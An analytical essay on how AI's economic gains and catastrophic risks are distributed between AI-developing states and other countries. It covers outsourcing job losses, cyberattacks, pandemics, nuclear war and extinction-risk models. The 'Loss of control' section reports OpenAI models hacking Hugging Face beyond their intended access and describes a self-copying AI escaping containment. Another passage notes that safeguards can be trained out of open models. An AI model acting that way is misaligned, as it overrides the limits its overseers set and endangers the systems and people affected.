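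The American evidence better supports the complaint that owners gain from AI while workers lose than the idea that the United States suffers as a country. Someone who owns shares in both an insurer that lays off clerks and the company that sells it AI gains twice from the layoffs, while a clerk who loses her job may own no shares.

### When the employer's customer is abroad

If the insurer's clerks work in Manila, the gains and losses fall in different countries. Suppose the insurer pays a Philippine contractor $1 million a year to handle claims, then replaces the contract with an AI system costing $300,000. The insurer saves $700,000 and the AI company receives $300,000, all of it in the United States. The Philippines loses the entire $1 million until its workers and managers find other work. This can happen even if no Philippine firm adopts AI.

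About 1.3 million people in the Philippines work in outsourced business services, such as call centers and data processing. The industry has also been an important source of jobs in India. Low AI adoption in either country does not protect these jobs, because an American bank can automate its customer service without either country's consent. The OECD's trade model includes this effect on exporters.

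The number of jobs lost depends on whether demand grows as fast as productivity. In a trial by Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues that the World Bank cites, customer support agents with an AI assistant got 15% more done. If all 1.3 million Philippine workers became 15% more productive and their customers wanted no additional work, about 1.13 million people could do all the existing work, and 170,000 would lose their jobs. If lower prices brought in 15% more work, all 1.3 million would still be needed. This calculation doesn't apply when an AI agent handles the entire call, because there is no worker to make more productive.

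Evidence of actual losses is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Freelancers are easier to drop than contractors with five-year agreements, so the decline may be an early sign of wider losses, or it may be particular to freelance work. According to the World Bank, some studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect.

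Data on South Asian employers support the idea that job losses from AI come through foreign connections. The World Bank found that after ChatGPT's release, job postings fell by 1.6% at firms more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed firms. The effect was larger among globally connected firms than among local ones. Multinational companies can easily move automated work across borders, but they may also have reduced hiring because they adopted AI sooner than local firms. Monthly postings for the white-collar jobs that AI could most easily replace fell by about 20%.

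These jobs are a small share of employment, but they matter to workers and to economic growth. Outsourcing employs only about 3% of Filipino workers, but many of them would otherwise struggle to find a middle-class job. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. If AI closes off this kind of growth, much of the harm will be jobs that are never created, which layoff counts don't include.

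India and the Philippines are therefore the strongest labor-market cases for the mismatch claim. The 4.5% average obscures this because it combines them with countries where most people farm, trade or do manual work. Job losses so far are much smaller than the mechanism could cause, but when jobs are lost, the savings go largely to the country that builds and buys the AI.

### Income after a layoff

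Exposure is also a poor measure of vulnerability, which for a laid-off worker depends largely on her unemployment benefit. Suppose, using invented rates, that benefits replace 60% of lost income in rich countries and 5% in poorer ones. If every automatable job disappeared, 14.2% of workers in rich countries would each lose 40% of their wage, equivalent to 5.7% of workers losing all of it. In poorer countries, 4.5% of workers would each lose 95% of their wage, equivalent to 4.3% losing all of it.

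The gap in average losses between workers in rich and poorer countries narrows from a factor of 3.2 to 1.3, with workers in rich countries still losing more. Workers in poorer countries would lose more on average only if rich countries replaced more than about 70% of lost income. The comparison changes considerably for total losses, because poorer countries have many more workers.

| Out of 1,000 workers worldwide | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
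|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200 | 800 |
| Automatable jobs | 28.4 | 36.0 |
| Share of automatable jobs | 44% | 56% |
| Unprotected equivalent | 11.4 | 34.2 |
| Share of unprotected losses | 25% | 75% |

Once protection is counted, rich countries' share of the harm is only a little above their 20% share of workers. Harm is measured here as the share of wages lost, so the result doesn't depend on the dollar value of those wages.

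Real data would raise some of these figures and lower others. The World Bank reports that three out of four people in low-income countries receive no benefits if they lose their job. In many low- and middle-income countries, 60% to 80% of workers are outside formal social insurance. It is therefore believable that benefits replace 5% of lost wages on average. But people with automatable jobs, such as clerks and call center agents, are more likely than farm workers to have a formal contract. If their benefits replaced 30% of lost wages, the unprotected share in poorer countries would fall from 4.3% to about 3.2%.

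Benefits in rich countries also run out. If a benefit replaces 60% of a worker's income for six months and she is unemployed for a year, it covers only 30% of the income she loses. The unprotected share in rich countries would then rise from 5.7% to 9.9%. Both corrections widen the gap in the original argument's direction, with workers in rich countries losing more.

A lost wage does more damage to someone without savings. An American family that loses 40% of its income may sell a car, while a family in rural India that loses the same share when a son loses his call center job may take his sister out of school. If we measure lost wages only as a percentage of income, these harms look similar.

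Informal work makes job losses from AI hard to see. Someone who can't afford to be unemployed may sell food or drive a motorcycle taxi a week after losing an office job. Official unemployment stays low even if she earns half as much as before. If many others did the same, they would push down earnings for existing taxi drivers, whose work never involved computers. To measure vulnerability, researchers would need to know what displaced workers earn a year later, as well as how many are unemployed.

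Insurance also doesn't help people who are never hired. In emerging markets, 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the next decade, and the World Bank expects only about 420 million new jobs. A graduate in Manila who would have joined a call center in 2028 has no wage to insure. Rwanda's EjoHeza savings program lets informal workers keep the same account when they change jobs, which would help a taxi driver who loses his passengers, but only if he had already saved some money.

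### Most rich countries don't build frontier models

Even if rich countries bore most of the job losses, the states that develop AI might not. Of the 47 high-income countries in the World Bank's exposure estimates, only the United States builds many of the world's frontier models. China, the other main AI-developing state, is a middle-income country and belongs to the group whose average exposure is 4.5%.

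The United States has about 4% of the world's working-age people and China about 19%. Applying the two averages to 1,000 workers worldwide gives 5.7 automatable jobs in the United States and 8.6 in China, out of a total of 64.4. Together the two countries would have 22% of automatable jobs and 23% of workers. China's true rate is probably above the average for poorer countries because it has more office workers than most of them. If China's rate were 8%, the two countries would have 32% of automatable jobs.

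The other rich countries have 16% of workers and about 35% of automatable jobs. Germany and Japan are much more exposed for their size than the world as a whole, and neither is a leading builder of AI. But they gain a lot from using it, and many rich countries have the means to support workers who lose their jobs.

The United States alone would have about 9% of automatable jobs, more than twice its share of workers, which somewhat supports the argument that the gap is overstated. But it plausibly captures 43% to 53% of AI's benefits, so its share of the benefits would still be about five times its share of the job risk.

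## Whether AI catastrophes would hit AI-developing states hardest

Job losses raise the United States' share of AI's harm only a little. Catastrophes might raise it much more, because a disaster involving AI seems likely to start where most of the AI is. The argument goes like this:

1. AI-developing states host most of the data centers, and their banks, hospitals and armies depend on AI the most.
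2. In a war over AI, an enemy would attack those states first.
3. A system that goes wrong will do so first on its developer's own network, and next among the developer's customers, who are mostly nearby.
4. So AI-developing states would suffer most of the damage.

The first three steps are plausible, at least for the United States, which leads in data centers. But they mostly concern exposure, and a state can be hit first by a disaster without losing the most people.

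### Why the more exposed state can lose fewer people

The expected loss of life from a possible disaster is *p* × *E* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that it happens, *E* is the exposure (the number of people in its path), and *V* is the fraction of those people who die. The earlier power-grid example gave two countries the same exposure, but in this hypothetical example state A is much more exposed than state B.

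| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major attack on the grid within ten years | 10% | 4% |
| People who would lose power | 50 million | 20 million |
| Deaths per million people without power | 20 | 500 |
| Deaths if the attack happens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 400 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the expected number of people who lose power in each state, 5 million in A and 0.8 million in B. A is 6.25 times as exposed, but B is 25 times as vulnerable, so B's expected deaths are four times A's. In general, the less exposed state can expect more deaths whenever it is more vulnerable by a larger factor than the other state is more exposed.

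Dependence on AI can make a rich state more vulnerable as well as more exposed. If A's hospitals had thrown out their paper records and couldn't treat patients without computers, an attack might kill 200 people per million instead of 20. A's expected deaths would then be 1,000, compared with B's 400. A village clinic that never had a computer would barely be affected by the same attack. So the argument could hold for some catastrophes but not others.

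### Attacks on infrastructure

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Rich countries are obvious early targets because they have more to steal and more systems online. Britain took pension and disability payment portals offline as a precaution after an attack in November, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. The prime minister confirmed that the attackers used AI and said Britain had more cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. These attacks are consistent with the idea that rich countries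 get hit first, but Britain isn't one of the two main AI-developing states.

AI-developing states also get the earliest help with defense. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It let selected organizations use the model to check their own software through Project Glasswing. IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door* points out that the first 50 or so partners were all American. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of those countries. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and India is the only one that isn't rich.

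The partners' work protects many people elsewhere, though. Mythos found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and fixing them protects users in Lagos as well as San Francisco if they install the update. The benefit doesn't reach software that only one ministry or bank uses. *Mythos shows that in age of AI, no system is safe*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that Glasswing helps well-funded companies but leaves custom, old and underfunded systems essentially untouched, and that India runs a lot of government and finance on old software. India's later admission to the program helps the organizations that joined, but probably not a district office with a twenty-year-old database.

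Finding flaws is also much faster than fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, a security company, presents this as a failure of the program. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that the ledger covers only open-source projects and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. If so, large American companies may be getting safer much faster than the ledger suggests, while fixes to the free software that everyone shares depend on overworked volunteers. The damage from these flaws has been small so far. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that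 it could credit to Anthropic.

The most important security findings of 2026 reached governments even less evenly. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an American company that carries a lot of internet traffic, said he had been briefed too. Governments less close to the US may have learned of it only from the public warning on December 2, which didn't name the algorithms.

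A few days' or weeks' delay wouldn't matter much by itself. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which don't share the weaknesses, are available to everyone. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and people with reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Replacing encryption inside a large organization's own network is much slower. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish by mid-2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Sen, in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, quotes the US National Security Agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later, so spies could still read what a ministry sent in 2028 even if it switches in 2032.

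The National Security Agency also spies on foreign governments. Constantin (2026) relays a report that AI labs told the agency they could plausibly break encryption with more compute. If the agency could use such a method before anyone else knew how it worked, the discovery would benefit the United States and put the countries it spies on at risk.

Attacks on infrastructure would probably hit rich states first, but the heaviest loss of life could easily be elsewhere. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a forum post that calls its own conclusions tentative, suggests that a place with fewer electrical engineers would take much longer to restore a hacked grid. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect more deaths there, but no cyberattack has yet killed people on the scale of a catastrophe, so there is no record to check this against.

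### An engineered pandemic

Pandemics do have such a record. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without COVID-19. The estimate includes people who died because hospitals were full. The population shares below are approximate.

| Income group | Share of world population | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 15% |
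| Upper-middle | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle | 43% | 53% |
| Low | 9% | 4% |

COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries have many more of them, yet their overall death rate was only about average. If people of the same age had been equally likely to die everywhere, rich countries' share of the deaths would have been well above their 16% share of the population. The poorest countries appear to have had the lowest death rate, but their 4% share of the deaths is uncertain because many of them don't record most deaths and WHO had to estimate the numbers with a model.

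An engineered disease might kill young adults as easily as old people, as the 1918 influenza did. Poor countries would then lose the protection of their young populations, while rich countries would still have the advantage in hospitals and vaccines. At the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than a tenth in low-income countries.

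A country that gets a vaccine late can easily have a higher death rate than one the disease reaches earlier. Suppose a new disease infects 3% of a country's people each month until a vaccine arrives, and kills 1% of those infected. It starts in country A in January and reaches country B in April. A gets the vaccine after 12 months, and B gets it a year later. The disease spreads for 12 months in A and 21 months in B, so it kills 360 people per 100,000 in A and 630 in B.

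The two main AI-developing states fared very differently in the COVID-19 pandemic, and their experience suggests that wealth doesn't guarantee protection. WHO estimated that the United States had about 930,000 excess deaths, 6% of the world total, with only 4% of the world's population. Its estimate for China was close to zero, but China's lockdowns only postponed many deaths, and the wave after they ended in December 2022 probably killed more than a million people. American hospitals and early vaccines didn't make up for the country's other problems, so the leading AI-developing state could again suffer more than its share of deaths in an AI catastrophe.

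COVID-19 is a reasonable guide to how quickly a disease crosses borders and who gets vaccines first, but a weaker guide to the effects of a deliberate attack. Someone who wanted to hurt the United States might release a pathogen in several American cities at once, and if it killed quickly enough, the early deaths there could outnumber the later ones abroad. A disease deadly enough to keep factory workers at home could also stop vaccine production for everyone.

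### War between great powers

AI might contribute to a nuclear war in several ways. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) worries that military AI could cause false alarms in early-warning systems, expose nuclear command systems to cyberattack, and make states doubt that they could retaliate after an attack. A state that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to strike first. The most likely combatants would be the United States, China and Russia, so step 2 of the argument is most convincing for nuclear war.

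The famine afterwards would kill many more people than the bombs, because burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues used a climate model to estimate the cooling, and crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would still produce. They then calculated how many people that food could keep alive two years after the war if countries stopped trading it.

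| Scenario | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest war | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest war | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The United States and Russia have about 480 million people between them. Even if all of them were among the 5.3 billion without food, more than 90% of the starving would live in other countries, mostly ones that had fired no weapons.

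The combatants fare badly too. Crops fail worst in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, which include most of the United States, China, Russia and Europe, while Australia and New Zealand do comparatively well. If the famine killed everyone in the United States and China, which have just over a fifth of the world's population, they would make up about 1.75 billion of the 5.3 billion deaths, or a third. The average American or Chinese citizen would then be in more danger than the average person elsewhere, but two thirds of the deaths would still be outside the two countries.

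Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory has estimated far less for a war between India and Pakistan. With little soot, most deaths would be in the combatant states, and the argument would be right about nuclear war. A conventional war over AI would not darken the sky, but it would interrupt trade in food, fuel and fertilizer. That would most hurt countries that import these goods and have little money to outbid others, though the fighting itself would kill people mainly in the countries at war and on their borders.

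### Loss of control

In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The developer and the victim were both American companies, as expected from step 3. AI companies test their newest systems on their own networks, which connect most closely to other technology companies.

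If people contain a failure within days, the damage stays near where it started, so the place of origin matters a great deal. It matters less if a system can copy itself. Such a system would need computing power, so it might spread to large data centers, most of which are in AI-developing states. It might equally spread to badly defended servers that nobody watches closely, which exist everywhere. By the time people noticed, the country where it started could be one of many affected.

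Where an AI catastrophe starts also affects which governments can respond. The American government can order a data center in Virginia to shut down and can quickly reach the engineers who know the model best, while Kenya's government can do neither. Abungu and colleagues point out that governments in the Global South could try to slow down a dangerous model's computing, but would struggle to find out which data centers it ran in and might have no authority over them. Blocking access at the border wouldn't work well either, because people can get around it with VPNs. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) considers how such countries could act earlier by influencing how the world governs these risks.

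Less connected places have one advantage. If a failure disabled payments, logistics and communications for months, a farming district that eats most of what it grows would fare better than a city of ten million with three days' food in its shops. This is probably the best case for the claim that catastrophes would hit AI-developing states hardest. The case is weaker the longer the failure lasts, because farmers also need medicines, fuel and fertilizer from outside, and it doesn't apply to an AI system that kills everyone.

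The hack of Hugging Face is a small accident, and it is hard to say how well it represents a large one, so none of this amounts to a forecast. At most, we can conclude that people near the developer would face the early, containable failures, and that being better placed to stop a system would help them little once nobody could stop it.

### The case for greater vulnerability in the Global South

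Abungu and colleagues (2024) argue that AI able to match people at most economically valuable work would interact badly with weaknesses that many Global South countries already have. They don't count China or Singapore as part of the Global South. Of their six threats, the four that matter most here are economic harm, armed conflict, repression and loss of control. The other two are manipulation and the displacement of local cultures.

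On economic harm, they extend the worry about outsourced office work to factories. If robots can do a garment factory's work, poorer countries could also lose the manufactured exports that many have relied on to grow. Rich countries could lose jobs too, but they never depended on cheap labor to compete.

Abungu and colleagues begin their argument about armed conflict by noting that it is already common. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts in 2017 in which no government took part. They argue that autonomous weapons would let leaders fight without losing many soldiers, and so without losing much support at home, and would let small groups carry out large attacks. One objection is that poor countries and rebel groups couldn't get such weapons. They answer that foreign powers already supply drones to wars they have an interest in, that fighters can adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers,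 and that prices fall. All of this has happened with drones, so the answer seems strong. However, several of their own examples of AI in war come from Israel and Russia, which are not among the poorest or weakest states, so early use isn't necessarily concentrated in the most vulnerable ones.

AI could make repression easier because software can watch everyone at once and is unlikely to refuse an order, as a police officer or soldier might out of conscience. Many of the countries concerned were recently dictatorships and have only weak courts, privacy laws and civil society to prevent a return to one. Britain's cybersecurity agency estimates that about 100 countries have acquired commercial spyware, an older surveillance technology, according to Mediafax's *Serviciile britanice*, and governments have used it against journalists and dissidents. But China is among Abungu and colleagues' main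 examples of AI surveillance, so people in at least one AI-developing state bear this risk too. When a government buys these tools to use on its own citizens, it shares the blame with the state that built them.

Loss of control fits the pattern least well. For each of the other threats, the paper identifies something that makes the Global South more vulnerable, such as reliance on cheap labor or weak courts. It also describes how AI that pursues the wrong goals could cause mass death, but gives no reason why more people would die in the Global South than elsewhere. Instead, it argues that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor got most of its benefits. That argument supports premise 3 of the mismatch claim, and it would hold even if the risk were the same everywhere.

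The paper is therefore good evidence of vulnerability, but it gives almost no estimates of how likely or how large these harms are. A reader could accept all of it and still think that the United States and China face more total danger from AI because they are more exposed.

### How cheap models spread the means of misuse

Falling prices and open-weight models do the most to spread AI's benefits, but they also reduce that difference in exposure. Attackers concentrate on rich targets partly because attacks are expensive. Suppose an AI-run attack on a hospital costs $100,000 in inference. A criminal would pay that for an expected $2 million ransom from a hospital in Boston, but not for an expected $20,000 from a provincial hospital in Peru. If the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls 13-fold in a year, as it has recently, the attack costs about $7,700 and the hospital in Peru becomes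 worth attacking too. Boston is still the better target, but with enough cheap AI the criminal can attack both.

Developers of closed models can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI at first limited the most powerful cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Developers lose these controls once people download an open model, and users can often train its safeguards away. Open models lag closed ones by a few months, so defenders get a head start. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to release models as capable as Mythos, without safeguards against misuse, within 6 to 12 months.

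A head start is useful only to those who can fix their flaws before it ends. If attackers get such a model after eight months, a bank that needs three months to find and fix its flaws will be ready, but one that needs 14 months will be exposed for six. The slower bank may never have had access to the restricted model, in which case it can't start looking for flaws until the attackers can. Open models then help it catch up, since it can run one on its own code without permission, but it still needs programmers to make the repairs.

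So open models change the distribution of both benefits and risks. In the earlier example, state A's share of the benefits fell from 60% to 40% when everyone else's benefits rose from 400 units to 900. Suppose the same models also increase misuse abroad enough to cut A's share of the total harm from 20% to 15%, while the harm to A stays at 20 units. A's ratio of benefit to risk is then 2.7, and everyone else's is 0.71. Without the extra misuse, the ratios would have been 2 and 0.75. The gap still narrows from the original 3 and 0.5, but by less than if only the benefits had changed.

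Everyone else is also better off on balance in this example, because they gain 500 units of benefit and suffer about 33 more units of harm. This result depends on the example's assumption of 100 units of expected harm. If AI's expected harm were 2,000 units, the same change in shares would add about 667 units to their harm, and the open models would leave them worse off on balance.

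## Whether everyone loses equally from human extinction

Who survives the catastrophes considered so far depends partly on wealth and location. Nobody would survive extinction, so it seems to be the one AI risk that no state can shift onto others. But the claim that everyone shares this risk equally could mean that everyone has the same chance of dying, that each person would lose the same amount, or that each country would.

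Everyone faces the same chance of dying from human extinction, almost by definition. If AI killed every human next year, no bunker or hospital would have saved anyone. The only exception is people who die before it happens. If extinction came in 2060, a 75-year-old today would be much more likely than a child to have already died of something else. This difference hardly matters if extinction comes soon.

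If everyone has an equal chance of dying, state A still bears 20% of the risk, as in the original example. The other two meanings could change that share because they concern how much people and countries lose when everyone dies.

### The years each person loses

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone soon. A 30-year-old in a rich country, with 50 expected years left, would lose about six months of life expectancy. A 30-year-old in a poor country, with 35 expected years left, would lose about four months.

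The person in the rich country loses over 40% more years, but both people lose 1% of the life they have left. Neither measure is obviously right, since someone with fewer years left may value each year more.

Both measures compare extinction with life as it is now. If AI could also lengthen lives, that possible gain matters too, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it matters most. He asks when the world should launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and he takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

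His simplest model works like this:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left.
2. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life is then about 1,400 years.
3. If it fails, which has probability *x*, everyone dies immediately.
4. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

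The 97% comes almost entirely from the size of the prize. If success added 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would be 33%.

The model also doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, as Bostrom pointed out in the comments under an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The model compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. It also values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. His later models relax both assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting about eight months gives the highest life expectancy. If the risk is 50%, research can't reduce it, and people discount future years at 3% a year, they should never launch.

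### Whether the worse off have less to lose

Bostrom argues that people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose from a failed AI launch and more to gain from a successful one. In a hypothetical example, success gives everyone 60 good years. A comfortable person who expects 40 good years without it should accept an extinction risk of up to 33%. Someone whose next 40 years will be half as good has the equivalent of 20 good years to lose, and should accept up to 67%. Bostrom adds that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

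If he is right, the mismatch claim has a serious problem. Most of the people whom AI-developing states expose to the risk of extinction live in other countries, and many of them are poor. They would have the best reasons to want the gamble.

People in poor countries may have more years to lose on average than people in rich ones, because their populations are younger. Bostrom disagrees. He notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and writes that younger populations narrow the gap in average remaining years but do not close it. He gives no figures for individual countries, however, and a rough calculation suggests that the gap runs the other way. His world average of 40 years is roughly life expectancy at birth minus the median age. The same subtraction gives about 46 years for low-income countries as a group, where life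 expectancy is about 65 and the median age about 19, and about 40 years for high-income countries, where the figures are about 81 and 41.

This shortcut is crude, and people in the countries with the lowest life expectancy may still have fewer years to lose. But the average person in a poor country probably has at least as many years to lose as the average person in a rich one. The claim that the poor have less to lose then depends on their remaining years being worse, which is much harder to measure and which many poor people might dispute.

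### Who would get the longer lives

Bostrom's argument also depends on the poor receiving the benefits. He notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope. How the gains are distributed is the central question for the claimed mismatch between who benefits from AI and who bears its risks.

Suppose that after a successful launch, a woman in Malawi has only a 10% chance of getting the new treatments, and otherwise lives her 40 years. Her life expectancy is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, so launching raises her life expectancy overall if the extinction risk is below 77%.

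| Her chance of getting the treatments | Highest acceptable risk if they give 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if they give 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

So the argument can hold even if access is very unequal when AI adds centuries to people's lives, but not when it adds only a few decades. Delayed access does less damage than no access. At Bostrom's average death rate, if the treatments reached Malawi ten years late, about a fifth of the people there would die waiting, but the rest would still get them.

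One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. That would raise the world's average life expectancy by about four and a half hours. Launching superintelligence would then raise the average only if the extinction risk were below roughly 1 in 80,000, and any risk would leave everyone but the billionaires worse off.

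### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström objects to the values behind the calculation. He argues that Bostrom counts people's well-being but not most of their preferences. He expects that ordinary people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster, let alone 95%, for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, whom the person-affecting perspective excludes. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

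Häggström's guess about ordinary people is plausible, since few societies make much effort to extend life radically. If people in poor countries don't want radical life extension, it can't make up for their share of the risk.

Jan Kulveit makes a similar complaint in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy years includes none of this. Bostrom answers that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for aging parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel. This reply covers only living relatives, and Bostrom concedes that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

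Even a weak preference of that kind changes the results a lot. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years before launch instead of eight months. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

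### Why richer people may accept less risk

Longer lives are only one possible benefit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, mostly considers faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a small chance, δ, of killing everyone. His utility function, which gives the value of a year of life with consumption *c*, is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

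Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. If average American consumption, about $40,000 a year, is set to 1 and γ is 2, Jones's estimate of what Americans will pay for safety implies that *ū* is 7, so *u*(*c*) is 7 − 1/*c*. An average American then gets 6 units of utility a year. Infinite wealth would add one unit, and extinction would take away all six. Somebody with half the consumption gets 5 units and would gain two from infinite wealth and lose five from extinction, so the poorer person has more to gain and slightly less to lose.

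Jones then divides the value of a year of life by a year's consumption, which gives

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*) = *ūc*^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. For an average American, *v* is 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if δ*v* is less than the growth rate, *g*, so the highest acceptable risk is *g*/*v*. With growth at 10%, this gives the following limits. The γ = 1 column uses the logarithmic version of the function, in which extra consumption loses its value more slowly.

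| Yearly consumption | Highest acceptable risk per year, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk per year, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

In both columns, richer people accept less risk for the same percentage growth, but the difference is small in one and large in the other. The formula also fails for poor people, who matter most to this question. With γ at 2, it gives a negative value to any life with consumption below about $5,700 a year, yet billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living. Jones fitted the numbers to Americans, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

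The comparison also assumes that AI brings everyone the same growth. If AI gave the person on $20,000 growth of only 1% a year, her limit in the last column would fall from 4% to 0.4%, well below the average American's 1.7%. In the OECD researchers' trade model, described earlier, AI's effect on growth varied roughly tenfold between countries. So poorer people might accept a greater risk than richer people for the same growth, but still have reason to reject that risk if they would get much less growth.

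When AI also prevents deaths, people at all income levels should accept more risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars. In a more detailed version of the model, with γ at 2, Jones finds that society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. If AI also cuts death rates in half, the limit rises to 29%. Bostrom's limit is much higher, at 97%, but he assumes that lives become 35 times as long, while Jones assumes that they double.

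Differences in willingness to take risks could also affect what governments do. Chevalier (2025) warns in *Existential AI risk* that if the United States limits AI development for safety, countries that value immediate economic gains more may respond by taking more risk. Some of the danger to Americans would then come from states that, under the mismatch claim, are only victims.

### Valuing lives by income

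Economists often put a price on a risk to life by asking what people pay to avoid it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and this amount is called the value of a statistical life. Using about that value, Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's income per person. The calculation gives this result even if future generations count for nothing.

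People with less money pay less for safety. Chevalier notes that income per person and estimates of the value of a statistical life are both about half as high in Europe as in America. If this pattern holds everywhere, each country's loss from extinction, in dollars, is proportional to its total income. High-income countries have 16% of the world's people but around 60% of its income, so they would bear most of this loss.

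The choice of measure matters a great deal for state A, which has 20% of the world's people and 60% of the benefits.

| How to count the loss from extinction | A's share of the loss | Ratio for A | Ratio for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life equally | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| By years left, with 50 in A and 35 elsewhere | 26% | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| By income, with A earning half the world's | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

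If the loss from extinction is measured in years of life, the gap between who benefits from AI and who bears its risks changes little, though it would widen slightly if people in places that benefit less have more years left. Measuring the loss in income nearly removes the gap, even though everyone's risk of dying stays the same.

There is good reason to doubt comparisons between countries based on the value of a statistical life, because it depends on how much money people have. A farmer who earns $1,000 a year can't pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, however much she wants to live. Governments use the measure mainly to decide how to spend their own citizens' money, for example on safer roads, and for that purpose it makes sense to ask what those citizens would give up. Using it to compare countries implies that the death of one American is as bad as the deaths of dozens of Malawians,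 which hardly anyone believes.

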